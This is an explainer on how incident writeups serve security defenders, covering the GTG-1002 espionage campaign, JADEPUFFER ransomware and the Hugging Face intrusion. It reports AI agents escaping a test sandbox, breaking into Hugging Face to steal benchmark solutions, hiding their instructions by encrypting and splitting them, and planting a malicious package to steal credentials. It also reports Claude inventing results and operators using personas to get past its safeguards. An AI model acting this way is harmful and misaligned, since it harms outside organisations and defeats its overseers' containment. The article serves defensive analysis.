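# How independent technical writeups of frontier-lab incidents create shared knowledge for security defenders

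## What does a security defender need from an incident report?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When a lab's own model takes part in a security incident, the lab sometimes publishes an account of it, called a self-report. An independent writeup is a technical account of the same incident by anyone else, such as the company that suffered the break-in, the maker of a faulty product or a security firm. Defenders, the people who protect an organisation's computer systems, read both. Most had nothing to do with the incident, but want to know whether the same thing has already happened to them and how they would notice if it happened in future.

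### Misuse incidents and test incidents

In a misuse incident, someone uses a lab's model to attack others. The US non-profit MITRE lists one from September 2025 in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacker techniques and campaigns, which gives each entry a stable identifier. A group with likely links to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators split each attack into small tasks and invented personas to get past the model's safeguards, and the agent did most of the work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November.

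In a test incident, nobody intends an attack. Labs measure how well a model can hack by giving it a puzzle inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and they switch off some safeguards so that the score reflects its full ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models under such a test had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three cases Anthropic found in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's models had exploited a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor or not yet fixed, whereas Claude had found an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew was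 open.

What a defender can do with a report depends on whether it covers a misuse incident or a test incident. In a misuse incident, the human adversary can also read the report and change methods. The lab sees what passed through its model, but much of the evidence of damage is in the logs of companies it may never have dealt with. After a test incident, the lab has the transcript, which records the agent's actions and sometimes its reasoning, and it can shut the model down. That agent will probably not return, so blocking the addresses it used achieves little. Other attackers may well use its methods, though. OpenAI warned in its August 2026 technical report that hostile groups may adopt teams of autonomous attacking agents.

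### The defender's vocabulary

One of Anthropic's three cases contains most of what a newcomer needs. During an exercise, Claude found fictional setup instructions for new staff that included installing a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude created a malicious one and uploaded it to the real registry. It stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The malicious code sent the company's credentials to a collection point, and Claude used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

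The package's name and the collection point's address are both indicators of compromise. The US standards agency NIST (2017) defines indicators as technical artifacts or observables which suggest that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have happened. Defenders use them to "identify, trace, and block" malicious activity, according to *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, by Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues. Claiming a package name that a document mentions but nobody owns falls under tactics, techniques and procedures, which describe how an attacker behaves. Once PyPI had removed the package, its name helped only those checking whether they had installed it during that hour, but the same technique still works with other names.

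Defenders look for signs of an attack in telemetry, the logs and event records that their systems produce. They rarely read it line by line, and instead write detection rules that raise an alert when the telemetry meets certain conditions. For an attack that uses a malicious software package to steal credentials, a crude rule would match the package's name. A better rule would raise an alert whenever a newly installed package reads stored credentials and then contacts an unfamiliar address.

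When an attack depends on a flaw in a product, defenders also need the flaw's CVE, which is its public identifier. In *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in September 2026 about Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and relaying software packages. The Centre listed six version numbers below which an installation was vulnerable and noted reports that attackers were already exploiting CVE-2026-82329. An administrator can compare those numbers with the installed version and upgrade without understanding the attack.

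### Why a domain is cheap and a behaviour is not

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report, with long technical appendices, on a hacking group it called APT1. David Bianco, a security analyst, watched how defenders used the report and concluded that almost none used it effectively. Many loaded its list of domain names into their monitoring tools, but few discussed the appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. In March he proposed the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators by how much trouble defenders cause an attacker by taking them away, and days later he extended it in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013).

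| Level, from the base up | What defenders match | What the attacker must do once they block it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | A fingerprint computed from a file's contents | Change one bit of the file |
| IP address | The numeric address of a machine | Switch to another, through a proxy or a rented network of hijacked computers |
| Domain name | A registered internet name | Register and host a new one |
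| Network and host artifacts | Distinctive traces, such as an odd browser identifier or a telltale file name | Work out which trace gave the tool away, then reconfigure the tool |
| Tools | Software the attacker brings along, even in altered versions | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The behaviour itself | Learn a different way of working |

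A new domain costs little or nothing and works across the internet within a day or two. A behaviour is harder to give up because the attacker relies on it. Bianco's example is "pass the hash", in which an intruder logs in with the scrambled form of a stolen password instead of the password itself. Many tools can do this, but a defender who recognises the act in Windows logs catches all of them, and the attacker has to find another way to move between machines.

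The ranking measures durability, and the more durable indicators tend to be less precise. A hash almost never matches an innocent file, whereas attackers' behaviour can resemble ordinary work. Elastic, a security software company, writes of the Hugging Face intrusion that commands from a hijacked program can look like the routine activity of a legitimate service account. Rules at the top of the pyramid therefore take more tuning, and Bianco accepted that reaching that level has drawbacks.

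The pyramid model also fits AI agents somewhat less well. Elastic observes that an agent can try many variations with little effort, and that one which keeps moving its control channel between public websites rarely leaves a stable domain behind. Indicators at the base of the pyramid are therefore even less useful than they were in 2013. The upper levels may also be getting easier for attackers to change. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses its agents had been using in its package server on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to pass messages through the same software. Elastic suggests watching for outcomes that an intruder can hardly avoid, such as a data-processing program suddenly opening a command shell or a stolen credential being used from an unusual place.

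### Where an outside author stands

What an independent author can verify depends on what evidence that author holds.

A victim's own logs show only part of an incident. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days before OpenAI came forward, it could reconstruct more than 17,000 events and work out which credentials the intruder had touched, but it could not tell which model was attacking. Motive was even harder to determine. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked. Some victims don't notice an intrusion at all. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the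 three organisations that Claude entered, and neither had detected anything.

The vendor of an exploited product can reproduce the flaw in its own code, establish which versions contain it and release a fix. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's models had found zero-days in self-hosted copies of Artifactory and announced a fixed version. But a vendor cannot see what an intruder did inside a customer's copy unless the customer shares the evidence. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that at least three CVE entries published on 27 July credited OpenAI researchers, but that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had confirmed that these were the flaws the models had used. It also noted that JFrog had not disclosed which version OpenAI was running. OpenAI's August report links CVE-2026-66384 to its agents' activity, but in an attack on OpenAI's own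 systems that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Vendors also have customers to reassure, and JFrog presents the episode as a model of quick repair.

An investigator whom the lab lets in can see things that no victim or vendor can. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Of the four positions, only this one lets an outsider check why the agents acted. But the lab sets the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates under study and could redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions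 was cut. The data lacked a small part of the activity, and the rest was so large that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

An analyst who works only from public documents doesn't need anyone's permission to compare the published accounts and check whether existing detection rules cover the behaviour they describe. Elastic did this for the Hugging Face intrusion, and also replayed the attack through its own product with mock data. Elastic states in its scope note that the result is not a one-to-one replay of Hugging Face's internal telemetry. If the victim or the lab got a fact wrong, analysts working this way will usually repeat the error because they have no logs to check it against.

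### Three tests of shared knowledge

A finding about an incident becomes shared knowledge when other defenders can find it, check it and act on it. To find it, people who had no part in the incident must be able to reach it by searching for a product, a technique or an identifier. To check it, they need evidence to compare it with, such as a log, a patch or a second account. To act on it, they need a step they can take, such as installing an update, revoking a credential, searching old records or writing a rule.

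The sentence "the attacker stole credentials" is true of so many intrusions that searching for it can't single out any one of them. Outsiders can't check it, and readers can respond only by changing every password in their organization.

MITRE's entry on the 2025 espionage campaign does better on the first test. It lists the behaviour under T1078, "Valid Accounts", and records that the attackers used harvested credentials to log in to internal databases, container registries and logging systems. A defender can look up T1078 and compare the campaign with others that share it. But the entry doesn't identify specific credentials, logs or times, so a company could not use it to check whether it was among the roughly 30 targets.

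Shortly before midnight on 11 July 2026, the Hugging Face intruder used a compromised worker's service-account token to read a secret for the tool that manages access to the company's clusters. A service-account token is the credential that a program, rather than a person, uses to identify itself. This description combines two of the accounts of the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report gives the credential and the time, while Elastic's account recommends using audit logs from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, to spot this kind of read.

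A defender can find this sentence by searching for the product or the type of token. Hugging Face can check it by opening the log for that hour. Outsiders cannot open the log, but they can compare the sentence with Hugging Face's own timeline, which, as Elastic summarises it, also describes the intruder reading a service-account token and cluster secrets. Defenders can act on the sentence because Elastic names a ready-made rule that covers a program's service account reading or listing secrets. A team that has never collected Kubernetes audit logs learns that it would have missed the event and can start collecting them.

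A report should name a credential's type and owner but never print its value, and it should leave out details that would expose the victims. Anthropic, for instance, gave the indicators from the malicious package directly to the PyPI team and withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations concerned. The exact minute of an event is mainly useful to people who hold other evidence of the same event, and is of little use to an outside defender writing a detection rule. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and the match gave both companies reason to think they were investigating the same intruder.

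## What did labs' reports of hackers misusing their models give defenders?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described how a group the company calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code and how much the model had done by itself. It gave readers no credentials, addresses or log entries to compare with their own records. Within days, security specialists were arguing about the report, largely over what Anthropic had left out.

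### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences, and their software handed out the small tasks to several instances of Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets, approved the step from scanning to breaking in, and decided what to take.

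The group relied mostly on existing open-source penetration-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which security staff use to attack systems with the owner's permission. Claude used them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. In one example, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a web server send requests on their behalf. It wrote an exploit, got in and began listing internal services. Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

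Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic also published a diagram of the system, a description of six stages of the attack and a second example, about a stolen database. It gave no domain names, addresses, file hashes, prompts, logs or ATT&CK identifiers, and it named none of the open-source tools. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving its reasons.

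### Did the campaign happen?

Whether the campaign took place, whether the 80–90% figure is accurate and whether the report is useful are separate questions, though the critics often made complaints about several of them at once.

Some critics doubted Anthropic's whole account. An offensive security specialist known as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, wrote that the paper "smells like bullshit" because readers could verify so little of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The security blogger behind mbgsec (2025) asked why Chinese attackers who wanted to stay hidden would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. That would explain the choice,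 but people could say the same of any group that got caught.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the missing evidence for the attribution. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. These working hours are weak evidence because a careful impostor could keep them too. The overlap in infrastructure is much better evidence, but outsiders would need the addresses to check it.

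Less than a day after the report came out, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, said in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* that such a disclosure would normally be backed up by technical indicators, statements from victims, a government agency's agreement on the attribution and analysis by other researchers. None of these came with the report. Bell added that their absence did not make the claims false, and that victims and governments often need time before they speak.

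None of the objections is evidence that the campaign did not happen. Anthropic had an interest in a dramatic story, but it also published facts that make the story less dramatic, such as the low success rate and the invented credentials. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that details like these "ring true", although he thought parts of the account were probably overstated. The campaign very likely happened roughly as Anthropic described, but the public evidence for it still comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

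### How much did Claude do?

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* relates that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. He wanted to see logs. Anthropic's own account partly answers his question. The operators lied to Claude about who they were and never showed it a whole attack at once. Claude's work for them was also unreliable. A system that tries small tasks against 30 organisations can fail most of the time and still break into a few, which is about what Anthropic reported.

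The percentage itself is harder to defend because Anthropic never defined it. PC Gamer noticed that the full report applies the 80–90% to "tactical operations", while Anthropic's website applies it to the whole campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that humans built the framework that drove Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Including that labour would lower Claude's share. The share would rise if Anthropic's two worked examples were measured by clock time alone, since the human spends about 3 to 5% of the total when the short estimates are paired with each other and the long ones with each other. Anthropic wrote that it based the figure on tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, but did not explain how it combined them.

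The evidence about speed is also weaker than it first looked. Anthropic's public summary initially put the peak at thousands of requests per second, a figure SC Media repeated. Fortune (2025) soon quoted a different wording, "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which agrees with the full report. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary network scanner can go much faster without AI. The pace therefore shows only that software was sending the commands, although Anthropic treated it as proof that an autonomous model was choosing them.

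Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the operation looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but was alarmed that their coordination was largely autonomous. They seem to disagree mainly about which part of the operation was new.

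Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in or where the model had gone wrong. She said they needed prompts, code samples and failures to learn from. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, which is more useful for planning than the percentage. If he is right, defenders should expect more intrusions from the same number of skilled attackers, whatever share of each intrusion the model carries out.

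### Could a defender use the report?

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He wrote that it had no indicators of compromise and that existing detections already covered the techniques in it, which were all off-the-shelf.

If existing rules already catch the tools, a well-equipped security team loses little by not having a list of this group's addresses, at least for future attacks. The list would have been more useful for finding past ones. By November the operation was about two months old, and GTG-1002 could have replaced any address it had used, but a company that kept its September logs could have searched them for the old ones. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, made this his main criticism in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage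 attacks* (2025). He pointed out that without indicators such as these addresses, defenders cannot tell whether the same campaign hit them too. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but an organisation that heard nothing had no way to know whether it was safe or whether Anthropic had missed it.

Klein replied that the indicators existed and that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop, but Anthropic hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. Sharing them privately helps the companies that receive them, and perhaps the customers who use those companies' security products. But a hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement gets no indicators to search for, and independent researchers have none to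 check. Publishing indicators also tells the attacker what to change, which can be a good reason to withhold them, but that would apply to nearly every threat report that security firms publish.

The missing technique identifiers are harder to excuse, because writing "T1078, Valid Accounts" beside a step in the attack reveals nothing about the victim and very little to the attacker. According to The Stack, OpenAI had mapped attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK in a threat report only the month before. The research firm Forrester was friendlier to Anthropic than most critics were, but its *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* also said that Anthropic's report would ideally have included such a mapping.

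Forrester nevertheless thought the release important, because only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers try to use their models. The operation depended on a loop in which Claude collected credentials, tested them and moved on to the next system, so Forrester advised companies to replace long-lived credentials with ones that soon expire. This is sound advice, which makes "nothing in the report" a little too harsh. However, many security teams had heard of the measure long before GTG-1002. The report gave them another reason to adopt it but did not help them find an intruder.

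Forrester's claim about visibility is only partly right. Normally only the lab can read the instructions an attacker gives its model, but outsiders can sometimes recognise a model's work by its results. Forrester itself mentioned a Google report from the same month on malware that calls a language model while it runs, partly to avoid detection. Such malware has to reach a victim's machine, where a defender may be able to capture it. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388, believed to have links to China, was using language models. The Stack noted that Volexity based this on the group's "nonsensical decisions" and the tempo and variety of its campaigns. Volexity also published indicators.

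### JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack seen from outside the lab

The fullest comparison comes from the security company Sysdig. On 1 July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what Sysdig believes to be the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent, whose operator Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, had the code that the agent sent to a machine it had broken into, but he could not see the agent's instructions as the lab could.

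That machine ran Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run Python code on an unpatched installation. It searched for passwords and keys to AI and cloud services, then used the machine to attack its real target, a separate production server with a MySQL database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand in a new database table. It had generated the encryption key at random and printed it once without saving it, so paying the ransom could not have recovered the records.

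Readers can examine Clark's evidence that the agent acted autonomously, which they can't do for Anthropic's 80–90% figure. He published the code, so anyone who thinks a prepared script could have done the same can use it to argue the point. The agent created an administrator account and failed to log in with it at 19:34:36 UTC. Twelve seconds later it tried a default password and prepared a simpler one. At 19:35:07 it deleted the broken account, changed how it scrambled the password and created the account again. The next login worked. Clark argues that no person could read the error, find the cause and write the 15-line correction in those 31 seconds. The code was also full of comments explaining why the agent was taking each step, which people rarely write in commands they will use once.

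Some of his other evidence is weaker. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from developer documentation, so the model may have recalled it from training data. But it is also a live wallet with 737 transactions, so the operator may control it. Clark says he cannot tell which, because he never saw the agent's instructions. He also doesn't know where the agent got the target database's password. The agent wrote that it had backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Clark found no proof of a copy and treated this only as the agent's claim. His caution seems right, given how often Claude invented results for GTG-1002.

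Sysdig saw the attack from the receiving end, but its evidence came from the Langflow machine rather than the victim's own logs. That machine seems to have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted for the intruder to read and a "jail" that kept copies of its files. Sysdig knows what happened on the production server from the commands that passed through the Langflow machine.

Even so, Clark's post let defenders do several things that the GTG-1002 report did not. An administrator could look up the CVE, check the installed version of Langflow and upgrade it. A security team could search old logs for the two addresses he listed, or look for a scheduled task that contacted one of them every 30 minutes. Researchers could examine the commands and judge the agent for themselves.

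Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reported on 20 July that the operator had returned to the same Langflow machine that month with ENCFORGE, purpose-built ransomware that encrypts about 180 types of file, including trained AI models and their datasets. When its first attempt to download the program failed, the agent wrote and revised a series of scripts to escape its container, the isolated compartment in which Langflow was running, and had a working version in under five and a half minutes. Clark published the program's hashes, which common threat-intelligence services did not yet recognise, and a rule in YARA, a widely used format for describing files by their contents. Half of the rule matches this exact build by its encryption key, while the rest matches names and messages in the underlying code and should still work if the operator makes a new version from that code.

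The second attack is also a small test of the argument for secrecy, and publishing the operator's indicators did not make them worthless at once. Clark's first post had included the operator's contact email and the address the attacks came from. Both appeared again in the second attack, and the email address was Sysdig's strongest reason for thinking it was dealing with the same operator. Only the server that supplied the ransomware was new. One careless operator proves little about state hackers, who have more reason to read reports about themselves.

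Sysdig sells products that detect this kind of attack, so it has as much reason as Anthropic to call an attack the first of its kind. There is little outside confirmation here either. WatchGuard, another security company, lists JADEPUFFER in its *Ransomware* database but notes that most of what is known comes from Sysdig's research.

### What Anthropic added in 2026

In June 2026, almost seven months after its original report, Anthropic published more details about GTG-1002. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 30 ATT&CK techniques in the campaign, under 13 of the catalogue's 14 broad tactics, though their discussion of the case gives ID numbers for only three. They also reported that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with penetration-testing tools. After Claude exploited the web server flaw, it collected login keys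 from internal systems and tokens from the victim's cloud services, including AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys. It then used them to move through the victim's cloud environment.

A cloud security team can use this to check whether its logs would show a public web server suddenly requesting service tokens, and whether anyone would get an alert. The new account also slightly narrows the claim about autonomy. Guru and colleagues say that a human directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine. In its database example in November, Anthropic had said that Claude downloaded the results and a human approved which data would finally be taken out. The two accounts may concern different victims or different stages of the theft, but they leave some doubt about who controlled the transfer.

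The June study, which mapped 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK, supports a more limited version of Forrester's argument. The most common technique, which 69% of the actors used, was developing capabilities, chiefly writing malware. Attackers do this on their own computers, where victims have no logs, so a lab is well placed to see it. Victims can much more easily observe attackers moving between systems inside their networks, but this made up only 0.7% of what Anthropic recorded. Labs therefore know most about the part of an attack that defenders are least able to act on. The sample may exaggerate this pattern because it includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail.

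The study also shows the limits of what an ATT&CK mapping could have settled in 2025. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 their maximum risk score of 100, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk actors. They argue that the group stood out because its software let Claude link the steps together. ATT&CK has no identifiers for that linking. A mapping would have helped defenders check their coverage, but it would not have shown whether Claude did 50% of the work or 90%.

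Anthropic's next general threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was released on 10 September and was much longer. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* put it at 154 pages, and only part of it concerns hacking. Most cases in the hacking chapters come with indicators, including the addresses attackers used, domains they controlled and the Telegram groups to which they sent stolen data. Anthropic also named malware and open-source tools, which it had declined to do for GTG-1002.

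| Report | Indicators for the public | ATT&CK techniques | Support from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | None; Anthropic shared some privately | None | None at publication |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | None | 832 accounts mapped; three identifiers given in the discussion of GTG-1002 | None for GTG-1002 |
| Anthropic, September 2026, hacking cases | Addresses, domains and Telegram groups in most cases | None; Anthropic uses its own names for the stages | Microsoft had described one group's methods |
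| Clark, 1 July 2026 | Addresses, contact email, ransom table name | None | WatchGuard relies mainly on Sysdig |
| Clark, 20 July 2026 | Addresses, file hashes, encryption key, YARA rule | None | Same contact email as in the first attack |

The best-supported case in the September report concerns GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage. The group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it offered them malware. Microsoft had reported on the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Defenders can therefore read both Anthropic's account, which draws on the attackers' work with an AI model, and Microsoft's, which draws on its own view of the attacks. This is close to the third-party analysis Bell had asked for, although Microsoft's report supports only the method of attack, not Anthropic's description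 of how much of the work AI did.

The GTG-20006 case also shows why indicators alone are of limited help to defenders. The group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until no product raised an alert. A list of the malware's file hashes may be out of date by the time anyone publishes it, though a company can still use the list to search past records.

Anthropic's reports left out details that defenders would need to fix some of the flaws they described. It reported that a hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. Anthropic gave neither a CVE nor the affected versions, so a site owner could not tell from the report whether to update. Another group found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in a month, and Anthropic did not name the products.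 Naming an unfixed flaw would be reckless, but Anthropic could have said whether it had told the vendors about each flaw. It said only that it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate.

Anthropic has thus answered Beaumont's complaint for most of its newer hacking cases by publishing the kind of detail it had earlier shared only privately. It has done much less to answer Tentler's. The September report states, for example, that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one theft, again without logs that would let an outsider check. The National (2026) quoted an X user still complaining about claims that "cannot be verified". Neither of the 2026 reports adds any indicators for GTG-1002, so a company that wondered in November 2025 whether it was among the 30 targets, and that has no sharing agreement with Anthropic, still cannot find out from what Anthropic has published.

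## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face pieced together?

None of the companies involved saw the whole intrusion. OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a package server, took over an application that a third party had left open on the cloud platform Modal, and attacked Hugging Face from there. The public learned of these steps in roughly reverse order, because Hugging Face spoke first and OpenAI's full technical report came almost six weeks later.

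### An intruder nobody could name

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had its own logs and a long record of the attacker's actions. A malicious dataset had run code on one of the servers that process uploaded data. The intruder then collected credentials and spent a weekend moving into several internal clusters. By then, Hugging Face had closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which may mean that no one was alerted that quickly on the weekend of the attack.

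Hugging Face's most striking claim was that an AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) pointed out that earlier attackers had used AI for single jobs such as writing phishing emails. Hugging Face could see that the agent seemed to run on software built for security research, but not which model was behind it. It considered whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's restrictions. Neither was right, because the models were running inside the lab that made them, and the lab had turned down their safeguards for a test.

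### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face had found the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and it wanted to use language models to read the attacker's log as well. It first tried frontier models through their makers' commercial services, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. The providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests.

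Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to work out the order of events and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the attacker's data, which contained credentials, never left the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the providers or publish the blocked requests, so outsiders can't tell how hard it tried or whether another wording would have worked. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run on their own hardware before they need it, which is sensible either way. The company said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. The software developer Simon Willison went further and called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure.

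OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for approved security teams. That may solve the problem of blocked requests for companies approved in advance, but they would still have to send an outside company the records of their break-in, including any passwords in them.

### OpenAI comes forward

Hugging Face did not know what had attacked it until 21 July, when OpenAI used records of its own tests to identify the attacker as a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing both on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. The models inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and broke in to get them.

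OpenAI also explained how the models had reached the internet. The test machines had no direct internet connection and could only install software through an internal server, which fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. The models found a zero-day in that server. OpenAI did not name the server software at this point, and nobody had yet publicly mentioned Modal.

OpenAI later revised its account of the order of events in the escape. In July it wrote that the models exploited the package server and then moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that an agent first took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, found its outgoing traffic blocked, and then used the package server to get around the block. Defenders can draw a more specific lesson from the August version, that the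 server trusted to fetch packages could also fetch other things.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July. The best new evidence in it was some of the agent's own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved while fighting off the intrusion. The logs were on a third party's machine that the agent had used to run the campaign, which Hugging Face calls a launchpad.

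According to the summary that Schneier on Security reproduced, the investigators matched the entries to shell commands and to answers the agent had submitted to its test. They then compared these with Hugging Face's own records from its dataset-processing servers and public interface. The agent had encrypted many of its instructions and split them into pieces, but the investigators deciphered most of them with the help of GLM-5.2. They identified about 17,600 actions, which they sorted into about 6,280 groups. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

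An Italian website's summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, breaks the 17,600 actions down by day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. OpenAI's later report dates the first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server to the morning of 11 July, so more than a quarter of the actions took place before the agents were inside. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts the time inside at about two and a half days. The total therefore covers the whole campaign as seen from the launchpad, but includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

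The timeline also corrected Hugging Face's first account. On 16 July the company had described two ways a malicious dataset could run code. It now explained that the first only made a server return the contents of its own files, including passwords and tokens. The second, called template injection, did run code, because the server treated text in a dataset's settings as instructions. A defender would look for different signs of each, since a server that is only leaking files may never start an unusual program.

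Hugging Face could now say which customer data the intruder had accessed: the contents of five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark called CyberGym, and some operational records of search queries.

By this point the victim's account was no longer fully independent of the lab's. OpenAI had contributed to the timeline, and Hugging Face cited OpenAI's statement for the escape from the sandbox. The description of events at Hugging Face rests on much stronger evidence of its own. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's report, which filled 23 pages when she printed it, with the short update that OpenAI added to its statement on 28 July. In that update, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They had used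 one account as a relay and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two.

### Modal's open door

Hugging Face had not named the company that hosted the launchpad. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, identified it as Modal in a comment to Reuters, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 July. One of Modal's customers had put a service online that let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes without logging in. Bubna said the agent had used this service but had not broken Modal's platform or the isolation between customers.

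Modal could check its own platform, but it had an obvious interest in blaming a customer. OpenAI's August report supports Modal's main point, since it describes agents gaining full control inside the customer's container but does not describe them getting out of it. However, OpenAI just quotes Modal on whether the platform itself was safe.

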